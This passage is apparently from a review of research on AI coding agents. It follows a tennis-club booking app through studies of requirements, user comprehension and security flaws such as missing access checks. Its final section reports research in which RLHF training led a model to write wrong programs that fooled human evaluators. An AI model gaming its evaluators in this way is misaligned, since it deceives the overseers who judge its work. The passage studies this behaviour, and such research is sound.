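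Their second example, the Cataract Calendar, is harder to check. It takes the date of an operation, the eye operated on and whether the patient has diabetes, and produces a month-by-month schedule of eyedrops. Doses may taper and differ between drugs, and a wrong schedule would look just as neat as a right one. The team plans quality checks and a hospital review before trying the tool with patients.

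Ong and colleagues propose three levels of scrutiny:

- **Personal tools** that use no patient data and don't affect clinical decisions need testing by their maker.
- **Team tools**, such as a department's scheduling app, need a second person to review the logic and a named person to maintain them.
- **Tools that patients use, that hold identifiable data or that could influence treatment** need formal validation and review by the institution, preferably with help from professional developers.

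If the tennis club's app were a hospital's, it would probably belong in the third group because of the phone numbers. Ong and colleagues also advise people to try unusual inputs, add one small feature at a time and save their main prompts. Saved prompts would at least give the secretary a record of what she had asked for. The article is a review by early adopters who chose examples that went well, so we can't use it to estimate how often clinicians' tools are wrong.

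Clinicians have an advantage because their work often gives them a standard outside the software to check it against. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a planning formula for laser eye surgery that ophthalmologists developed by prompting, using data from 1,268 eyes. *AI-assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes an app for tracking the radioactive seeds used in cancer treatment. Physicists oversaw its development and could presumably compare its records with the stock. The secretary has only her own memory and members' complaints to show her how court bookings ought to work.

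### Letting the agent ask

A good freelancer would ask the secretary who may see the phone numbers rather than expect her to think of everything, and perhaps an agent could do the same. Eibl and colleagues switched off GPT-Engineer's question-asking feature because Copilot had nothing similar, so questions might have fixed some of the omissions in their study.

The most favourable test is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork into tasks for agents. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. An agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help. A second copy of the agent with the same information answers questions about what the client wants, so the researchers can measure understanding separately from programming.

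GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models. It scored 87.5% on understanding the requirements, but its software passed all the acceptance tests in only 67 of the 100 tasks. The weakest model's software passed them all in 39 tasks. Models that understood the requirements better also built better software, although this could be because stronger models are better at both.

Real clients would be harder to work with than the simulated one, which had the complete requirements and a supervising program that corrected its answers. The agents also had instructions to ask about critical details. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements that were missing from the first request and came up later did so in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up after that, when a freelancer might already have begun building.

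Unless told to, agents often don't ask users for missing details. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) finds that website-building agents tend to treat an incomplete request as complete and write extra code to fill the gaps. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents seldom asked for clarification when the missing information was a constraint, such as which data they were allowed to use.

Agents also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, a different job from programming that raises the same problem. Of 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. On information-finding tasks, agents asked about the omitted requirement in 33 cases but went on to meet it in only 10 of them. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four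 simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that excess questions can waste the user's effort and bring in irrelevant information. The secretary could immediately say who may see members' phone numbers, but if asked whether to enforce access rules in the database or on the server, she would have to guess or let the agent decide.

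### Letting the agent write the specification

An agent could instead draft the specification and have the user correct it. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests something similar for requests that contain too little information, with the agent inferring the behaviour the user wants, or the reason for a new feature, and adding it to the task before starting work. If the secretary read "Any member can see every other member's phone number" in a draft, she would surely object. Eibl's participants give this idea some indirect support, because several noticed what they had left out once they saw a result.

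The draft specification has to be written before the code, or at least not be copied from it. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests generated from existing code tend to treat whatever the code does as correct. A specification an agent wrote by describing its own finished app would have the same weakness. It would still be useful if the secretary read it critically, but a full one might run to many pages, and she could easily approve it uncritically, as she does requests to run commands.

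She would also need the rules to still hold after later changes. Vir and colleagues had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, build an app for scheduling speakers at a workshop, with a rule that each speaker could have only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, all three systems dropped the original rule, although speakers can share a slot and still have only one each.

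Their own system lets users state a rule by clicking on the parts of the app it concerns. In a shop, for example, a user could specify that pressing "Apply" must change the total as well as display a message. The system then checks the code for a path that breaks the rule, and always returns the same result for the same code. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps, but its rules could express only 11 of the 23 faults that had arisen naturally in their earlier trials. The rules describe what should follow from an action in the app, such as pressing a button or loading a page, so they seem poorly suited to specifying what a stranger must not be able to fetch from the server.

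## Do users understand the code an agent writes for them?

Comprehension means knowing what is in a codebase, why it is there and what would happen if someone changed it. Naur thought nobody could change a program well without that knowledge. Suppose the tennis club decides that adults may book a court for two hours instead of one. The secretary can ask the agent to change the app. If she understood the code, she could also predict what else the change might affect, such as the confirmation emails, the rule about juniors and existing bookings.

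*Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025) cites studies estimating that developers spend between 52% and 70% of their time trying to understand code. People who direct an agent can skip most of this work, and several experiments have tested how much of the code they understand afterwards.

### Measuring comprehension

Researchers mainly use four kinds of test. The examples here apply them to the tennis club's app.

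| Measure | What a tester might ask | What a right answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these two booking checks is in your code? | Whether the person knows what either one does |
| Purpose | What is this function for? | Whether they know what depends on it |
| Effect of a change | What would happen if a slot lasted two hours? | Whether they could make the change |
| Extension | Add a waiting list without the agent | How much they owe to understanding, and how much to general skill or tidy code |

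Recall tests are the least informative measure of understanding, because someone who has forgotten how a page works can open the file and look. Asking users to extend the code is closest to real work, but the results are the hardest to interpret, because a weak programmer who starts from a complete program may do better than a strong one who starts from half a program.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, distinguish comprehending the program one already has from learning a general skill that one can use on the next program. The secretary could take a course in JavaScript and still not know how her app stores bookings. Feeling that the code is one's own is different from both. She might well feel that the app is hers, since it was her idea and she spent an evening on it.

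Most comprehension experiments give people code somebody else wrote. Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand their own code, because they assumed that people understand the code they write. Balepur and colleagues cite a single example of such a test, from 2010.

### Building a game with an agent

Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students at two US colleges 50 minutes to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. It resembles tic-tac-toe, but the board is five squares by five, each player places two symbols per turn, and a player wins by filling a row or column. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was or who had won.

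The researchers randomly gave each student one of two tools, both built on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed each change for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and was instructed to give only generic snippets a few lines long, so students using it had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers used the chatbot group instead of a group with no AI because people in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway.

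An AI model scored each game against 15 rules that the students had not seen. It agreed almost perfectly with one researcher on a sample of 20 games. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions. Another model wrote the questions by fitting templates to each student's files.

Students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games, but they understood their code less well. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. The scores for the four kinds of question varied a lot:

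| Kind of question | Agent | Chatbot | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognise your own code beside an equivalent version | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

With the four kinds of question weighted equally, students averaged about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot. The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where guessing would get half the answers right and students with the agent did only slightly better. But those questions mostly test memory. People who typed a line themselves will probably remember it, and not remembering which of two equivalent versions the agent chose does little harm. Without those questions, the gap falls from about 17 points to 11.

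The questions about purpose matter more. Students could see the snippet while answering, so they did not have to remember it, but those with the agent still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

The two groups scored almost the same on predicting the effect of a change. This result bears most directly on whether someone could foresee the consequences of two-hour bookings. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people working with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because students with the chatbot did worse on these questions than on any other kind.

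General knowledge may have been enough. One question asked what would happen if the label on the status message changed in the page's HTML while the JavaScript still looked for the old label. Anyone who knows web programming can work out from the snippet that the message would never update, without knowing the rest of the game. The secretary's question about two-hour bookings is harder because the relevant code could be in several files, and nobody would show her which ones. So the equal scores don't show that users of an agent can predict the effects of a change to a whole codebase.

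In both groups, students who did well on a short quiz on web languages beforehand also understood their own code better. Quiz scores predicted the accuracy of the game only in the chatbot group, because nearly everyone who used the agent built a good game. An employer or teacher who sees only a working website would therefore learn much less about whether its maker could explain it if the maker had used an agent.

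The students had some sense of how well they understood their code. Those who said they understood it tended to score higher, and their self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension. Most still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Others saw no reason to review the agent's changes when they could watch the game working in the preview.

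### Why the extension task came out nearly even

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for holding all four corners, a colour for each player, and a reset button. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot instead of the agent. Only 16% said they had expected to have to extend their code.

Students who had started with the agent scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average, but the uncertainty ranged from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment found no clear difference. This is odd if comprehension matters, because those students understood their code less well.

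Suppose there are two students, Ana and Ben. Ana's agent wrote a complete game, while Ben wrote his with help from the chatbot and ran out of time before his game could detect a win. To add the four-corner rule, Ana only has to add a case to the function that checks for wins, but she loses several minutes finding it because she has never read the code. Ben knows where everything is, but he has to write the win detection from scratch. They could easily finish at the same time, even though only Ana was slowed by not knowing her code.

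The scoring also favoured Ana. Six of the 12 rules for the second task failed automatically if the game had no way to place symbols or detect a win. Ben could lose marks for colours even if he understood how to add them, because his game had no symbols to colour.

Balepur and colleagues estimated the size of each effect with a statistical model. In terms of the 12 rules, its figures work out as follows:

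- The better starting game gained the agent's users about 2.1 rules.
- Their weaker comprehension cost them about 2.4 rules.
- Everything else about having used the agent gained them about 0.8 rules, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero.
- Together, these leave the agent's users about half a rule ahead.

Without the better start, they would have been about 1.7 rules behind. The result therefore reverses once the researchers control for the accuracy of the first game. If two students' first games were equally accurate, the one who had used the chatbot would tend to do better at extending theirs.

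The estimated effect of comprehension on extension scores is less certain than the finding that the agent reduced comprehension. The researchers assigned the tools at random but couldn't assign comprehension, and careful students may both answer questions well and write good extensions. The researchers also give two values for the share of variation in extension scores that their model explains, 34% in the text and 22% in a figure caption. Both leave most of the variation unexplained.

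The extension task shows how well people can change code without an agent, as they might have to during an outage or when the work is confidential. It doesn't show whether understanding the code helps people make changes with an agent, which is how most users, including the secretary, would ordinarily make them.

The experiment had other limitations. The games that students built with the agent averaged about 125 lines of JavaScript, and all the participants were students, with an average of about five years of programming experience. The comparison group also had some AI help, so people who write code entirely on their own might show a larger advantage in comprehension over agent users. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old. Students sent the agent about six prompts each, but a current agent might have built the game from one, giving them even less reason to look at the code.

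### When people can look back at their code

A larger experiment included professionals and let people consult their code while answering. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues report it in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, which *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* accepted in 2026. The results come from 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers.

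Each person did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. One task was to write something new, such as a program to manage a list of gift ideas. The other was usually to extend existing code, for example by adding scores to a game of Snake. Half the participants used AI for the first task and half for the second, so practice and tiredness should have affected both conditions about equally.

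After each task, OpenAI's o1 model generated questions about the code the participant had just produced. Most were about where in the code something happened, and others were about how it worked or why the participant had done it that way. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but couldn't use AI or search the web. Researchers checked every question and marked every answer by hand.

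The median task was 84% complete with AI and 35% complete without it, but the median share of right answers was lower with AI, at 87.5% compared with 100%. After adjusting for experience, task and other differences, the researchers estimate that using AI made a right answer about six percentage points less likely, with a plausible range of one to 11 points. Neither years of experience nor the number of lines of code had a clear effect on the answers, so the fall doesn't seem to result simply from having more code to explain.

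This fall is much smaller than the one in zic-zac-zoe, probably in part because participants could look at the code, as real owners can. They switched between the questions and their files more often after using AI, even relative to the amount of code. Many of the questions may also have been too easy. If most people working without AI answer everything correctly, the test can't measure how much better they understand their code than people who used AI do. The researchers also had to drop 21 of the original 90 participants, eight of them because they had written too little code for o1 to ask about, so those who remained were probably better programmers than the original group.

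The fall was larger on open questions, which asked for explanations and reasons, than on questions that asked people to find a line, but the study was too small to establish a difference between the two. A real difference would make sense, because someone who didn't choose an approach can read the code to see how it works but has to guess why the AI picked it.

Understanding also varied a lot between tasks. Undergraduates did about equally well with and without AI, perhaps because their tasks left them few choices. Master's students who wrote a set of tests for a movie database understood their work much less well when they used AI. Their median set of tests was 100% complete with AI and 42.5% without, but they answered an average of 55% of questions correctly with AI and 93% without. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The result still matters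 because tests are supposed to help people judge other code.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured what they call "code ownership", meaning people's ability to explain and answer for the code they had made. Participants had been working on the code minutes earlier, so the results don't show what they would remember six months later, when the code needs to change.

In the original version of *Comprehension-Performance Gap*, 18 graduate students added features to an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot. They finished faster and passed more tests with Copilot, and their comprehension scores did not differ. The comprehension result is plausible because somebody else had written most of the code in both conditions. But a later version has 15 students and "Comprehension Trade-offs" in its title, so it may no longer report that result.

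### Learning a new skill

It is easier for people to understand their own code if they know the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn those tools when AI helps them. They recruited 52 regular Python users, most of them freelance or professional developers. All of them had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once.

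Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. In four earlier trial runs, up to 35% of the no-AI group had used AI anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The paper reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants knew they would be quizzed, but they were also told to work as fast as possible.

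The gap was widest on questions about finding faults and narrowest on questions about reading code. People without the assistant had made more mistakes, typically three compared with one for people who had it, and had to work out each of them. Some of those mistakes came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz asked about.

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six groups:

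| Way of working | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
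| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who kept asking for fixes, roughly as Karpathy did with error messages, took the longest and learned the least. But they chose to work this way, and someone who already finds Trio confusing may be more likely to do so. The groups also had only two to seven people, so one or two unusual people could change the averages considerably.

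These results don't show that AI always gets in the way of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts kept their gains, while those who had used it to produce text lost them. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that AI assistance harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. That comparison is again between people who chose for themselves how to use the AI.

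The secretary doesn't need to know Trio, and she may not need to learn any programming. Learning matters more for the developers who are supposed to check agents' work. If they learn each new tool by having AI write the code, they may later lack the knowledge to find faults in it.

### What might help users understand their code

The easiest remedy would be for people to look more carefully at what an agent does. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, seven students accepted changes one file at a time, and their comprehension averaged 77.7%. Six sent another prompt, which automatically accepted the previous changes, and averaged 61.5%. Far more students accepted everything with one click, and they averaged 66.4%. The groups overlap because many students reviewed in more than one way.

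The students who accepted file by file had also scored higher on the quiz beforehand, averaging 71% against 60% for those who accepted automatically. Balepur and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for this, but with so few people it is only weak evidence. Even those who reviewed each file didn't match the average for students who had the chatbot. Clicking "accept" on each file might also become a habit.

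How students wrote their prompts also seemed to matter. Those who turned requirements into technical instructions, such as by naming the HTML tag where a message should appear, averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted in the requirements. Balepur and colleagues propose that when a user pastes in a requirement, the agent could encourage them to review the code and rewrite the prompt in technical terms.

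This seems like a poor remedy for people who can't program. The secretary can say that juniors may not book after eight, but not in terms of functions and tags. The remedy also conflicts with a good way to get the right software, which is to paste in a precise requirement word for word if someone has already written one. Doing so avoids the omissions that Eibl and colleagues found in people's prompts.

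In the Trio study, the two people who asked about the code after getting it had the highest scores of anyone using AI, which suggests that explanations may help. But in zic-zac-zoe, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 63.5% on comprehension, slightly lower than the students who pasted requirements. They may have asked because they were already lost. Timing might also matter, since an overview of the whole project gives people less to think about than an answer to a specific question about a line they have just received.

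Several products now offer settings meant to help people learn, such as the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and the Study Mode in ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin mention these settings but didn't test them. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to read explanations or review each file, so they don't measure how much comprehension either practice would restore.

Users might understand shorter code better. Among students who used the agent, those with fewer lines of JavaScript understood their games better, and so did those whose code had a smaller share of comments. The second finding is surprising because some students said comments had made the code easier to extend. Perhaps comments help people find where to make a change but not understand how the parts fit together. One student said roughly this, and added that not having fully reviewed the code made it much harder to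 understand everything.

*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) bases the claim in its title on a controlled experiment. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, such as sorting a list. An agent could easily label the algorithms it uses, but a label would help the secretary only if she already knew what that kind of algorithm does.

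A team could also have an AI question people about their code before they merge it, much as the researchers did. Martin-Lopez and colleagues discarded about one in ten of the questions o1 generated because they were trivial or made little sense, so the method works fairly well, but someone has to check the questions. Twenty minutes of questions after each task would use up some of the time the agent had saved. The team would at least learn which changes nobody can explain, and would learn this while the person who requested them still remembers the request.

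These three main experiments report results for 175 people, all of whom could program. A non-programmer would do badly on nearly every question about functions and tags, whether an agent or a freelancer wrote the code. The secretary could realistically learn which rules the app follows, where each one applies and which depend on one another. Before asking for two-hour bookings, she could list everything she expects to change, then ask the agent for its own list and compare the two.

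## Can users tell when generated code is wrong?

Suppose every screen of the tennis club's booking app works, but nobody at the club knows that any logged-in member can read every other member's record, including the phone number.

### A fault that no screen shows

When a member called Maria opens the page with her details, her browser asks the server for record 118, which is hers. The server checks that she has logged in, finds record 118 and sends it. If she changes 118 to 119 in the page's address, the server sends her Tom's record, because it never checks whose record it is. In simplified form, the code should look like this:

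```
require_login()
record = find_record(requested_number)
refuse_unless(record.owner == current_member or current_member.is_secretary)
send(record)
```

The club's app lacks the third line. Maria could use the app for years without noticing, because the links on her screens request only her own record, which the app handles the same way with or without the line. The secretary is even less likely to notice, because she is allowed to see every record the server could send her.

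Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* that someone without a technical background may be able to assess only an AI system's final output. They offer no data, but the club's app shows why assessing only the output could be a problem.

A short test for this fault logs in as Maria, requests Tom's record and passes only if the server refuses. The secretary could do this by hand if somebody showed her how, though in many apps she would need the browser's developer tools because the record number doesn't appear in the page's address. Thinking of the test is harder, since she has no reason to request a record that none of her screens offers. Programmers who read the code have a different difficulty, because they have to notice a missing line when every line they see is correct.

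### Knowing about flaws and checking for them

Non-programmers don't seem to be naive about AI-generated code. *From Prompting to Verification* reports a survey from early 2026 of 162 people who vibe code, with 54 non-programmers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the median answers:

| Statement, in brief | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
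|---|---|---|---|
| The code suits quick prototypes but is often flawed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust the code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again and don't debug by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

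Only the differences in the last two rows are unlikely to be due to chance. The groups are similarly aware of the flaws, but non-programmers more often get stuck when one appears. The researchers call this a possible "perception-action gap" and recommend testing it by observing what people do.

Respondents also reported how often they check generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only respondents who said they never check were non-programmers.

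All of this is self-reported, and "check" could mean anything from reading every line to pressing the booking button once, so the secretary could truthfully say that she always checks. People may also exaggerate how careful they are, and professionals perhaps have more reason to, because checking is part of their job. The groups are a bit uncertain too. Of the 96 people who described their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, a quarter put themselves in a different group the second time.

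The researchers also found that people who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often. Once the analysis accounted for this and for how much people vibe coded, being a professional no longer clearly made a difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. People may learn to check by writing code and seeing how it fails. If so, many non-programmers won't learn to, because 46% of them said they never code without AI.

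An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), examined 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Many of the people in them skipped testing, used the code exactly as the AI wrote it, or asked the AI to check its own work. The researchers warn of a new group of vulnerable developers who can build a product but can't fix it. The review can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers looked for accounts of people who did little checking and left out experienced developers who reviewed the code critically.

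### Looking for errors after a warning

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried to rule out the possibility that non-programmers miss errors only because they aren't looking for them. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

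Each person assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary TV company. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, had written and run the code for each analysis. Participants saw only a plain-English description of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

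Participants still missed many flaws. The researchers had identified at least one in every analysis, but participants found none of them consistently, and some that nobody found could lead to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried just $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed, although this takes no knowledge of statistics. In another task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants did not flag this, although they worked in marketing and sales.

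Participants were better at spotting something wrong than something missing. This is discouraging for the secretary, because the fault in the club's app is an omission. Participants could criticise technical content to some extent, and nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved some. But some of their objections were mistaken. One manager wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

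Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants descriptions that set out the AI's method in clear steps. For half the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives may have distracted them, since many were technical. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. These results are tentative because only nine people saw each version of a task.

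The experiment's results probably apply more to apps like the teacher's, whose totals and lists a user can compare with what she knows, than to access rules. Participants judged a description rather than a running program. No data scientists did the same tasks, so we don't know how many of the flaws an expert would have caught in the same time. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. That would help users, but it wouldn't make them better at finding the remaining ones.

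### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Programmers are better equipped than non-programmers to judge code, but they also find security faults difficult to spot. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

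| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder and no other | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, showed no clear difference. In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that pasted the student's name straight into a database command. This works for ordinary names, but someone who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it, an attack known as SQL injection.

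On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who gave insecure answers trusted it more than people who gave secure ones. Trust may have made them careless, or people who knew about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written better code, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

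One participant got a signing function from the assistant and fixed an error by loading a missing library. The participant then wrote tests, which passed, and submitted an insecure answer. Most of the insecurity on this task came from a poor source of random numbers. A signature made with poor random numbers is still valid, so a test of whether the function signs messages correctly will pass.

These percentages come from small groups, and the 21% who signed messages securely without the assistant were three out of 14 people. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other early experiments, neither of which found that assistants did much harm. In one, 58 students wrote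 a shopping list program in C, and those with AI made security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. In the other, 25 students and professionals did two tasks in C, and using GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure answers on the harder problems.

In a larger experiment of their own, Jost and colleagues hired 159 freelance developers to build a small website on which users could register, log in, and add or delete links. The developers used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security, then looked for five kinds of fault in the 138 websites that worked.

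| Share of working websites with each fault | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another website can make a logged-in user's browser send requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| The site accepts input without checking it properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Text that one user enters can run as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| The site stores passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
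| User input can run as a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |

On average, websites avoided 1.8 of the five faults without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for these differences. So this experiment doesn't support the claim that AI makes people's code less secure, and if anything, the websites made with AI were slightly more secure. The bigger problem is that all three groups did badly. Nearly all the developers left the first fault in their websites, with or without AI, even though they were paid and the researchers had asked them to think about security.

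Developers with more years of programming did somewhat better, although the paper gives two different figures for how much. Experience of security work or training didn't help. If anything, developers who had it scored slightly lower, and the whole difference came from the groups with Gemini. Developers' ratings of their own ability to write secure software didn't predict their scores either. One developer who used free Gemini admitted to being "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether the code was insecure. The researchers didn't ask developers how secure they thought their websites were, so the experiment doesn't retest the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found.

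Developers who distrust AI assistants on security may have little evidence for their distrust. Most participants interviewed for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) had security concerns and generally mistrusted the assistants, but few had encountered a security problem from using one. Their caution may have worked, or they may equally have had problems they never noticed, since a leak like the club's doesn't produce an error message.

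The easiest remedy is to ask the assistant for secure code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) finds that telling Copilot to review code and improve it according to security best practices sometimes leads to better code or useful recommendations. It also warns that assistants may suggest outdated methods they learned from old code. The secretary could type that instruction as easily as an expert could, and an agent might well add the missing line. But if the agent replied that it had reviewed the app and fixed two problems, she couldn't tell whether it had missed others.

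All these experiments tested assistants that a programmer consults while writing code, so they don't show how often faults occur in code from today's agents, which write and test a whole app before anyone sees it. The fault in the club's app is also not among those Jost and colleagues counted. Still, the experiments show that people with programming skills regularly accept working code with serious security faults.

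### How experienced developers supervise agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna et al., 2025) studied experienced developers, who ought to be best at catching an agent's mistakes. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others. All participants had at least three years of professional experience, and the typical participant had about ten.

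Most of the observed developers controlled the agent closely. All 11 who were adding features planned the work themselves, revised the agent's plan or had the agent refine their own plan. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. A typical developer averaged about two steps per prompt. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. They also ran tests, used the app by hand and stepped through code in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program to show what it is doing.

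Survey respondents similarly said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and 65 of the 99 said their own expertise was important for using agents well. They were happy to give agents simple or repetitive work. Only five called agents suitable for getting code right without anyone correcting or checking it, while 23 called them unsuitable. All eight who mentioned work that was high-stakes or involved private data considered agents unsuitable for it.

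The title is too strong, though. Three of the 13 developers were working on something unfamiliar, let the agent drive the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions closely and judged the results mostly by using the program. This way of working comes fairly close to vibe coding by Siddeeq and colleagues' stricter definition. One of the three, who was building a login system, reviewed the plan carefully in order to test each part, and rejected some of the outside software the agent proposed installing. But anyone who checks a login system mainly through its screens could miss a fault like the club's.

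This suggests that professionals, like the secretary, fall back on running the program when they leave the area they know. They have better instincts than the secretary about what to try, and they know there is something to worry about. This is a guess based on only three people, but it fits what users in Perry and colleagues' experiment said. One admitted that they were very weak at JavaScript and trusted the machine to know more.

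Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this supervision worked. They didn't plant faults or inspect the finished code. One developer had moved a project to a new framework in three days, a job he thought would have taken him two weeks, and said that since then, "I don't think we've caught a single bug." That could mean the code was excellent or that nobody had found the bugs yet. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had been active in projects related to AI, and only 6% replied. The developers they observed knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful than usual.

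### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Training can also make a model's mistakes easier or harder to find. Companies have commonly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to get high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain mistakes, training may favour answers that contain them.

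Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can tell when code from a small programming model is wrong. They first observed that evaluators typically checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers trained the model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests that came with each programming problem. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on any input.

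Training the model barely changed how many of its programs were correct, but the students approved 14 percentage points more of them. The students' judgements were wrong 31% of the time before the training and 46% after it. After the training, the model's faulty programs more often passed every test the students wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

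A wrong program can pass sensible tests. For example, a club's booking program might prevent double bookings by comparing start times. When a user tests it, it correctly refuses a second booking at three o'clock and accepts one at five. But once the club allows two-hour bookings, one member can book from two to four and another from three to five, because the start times differ.

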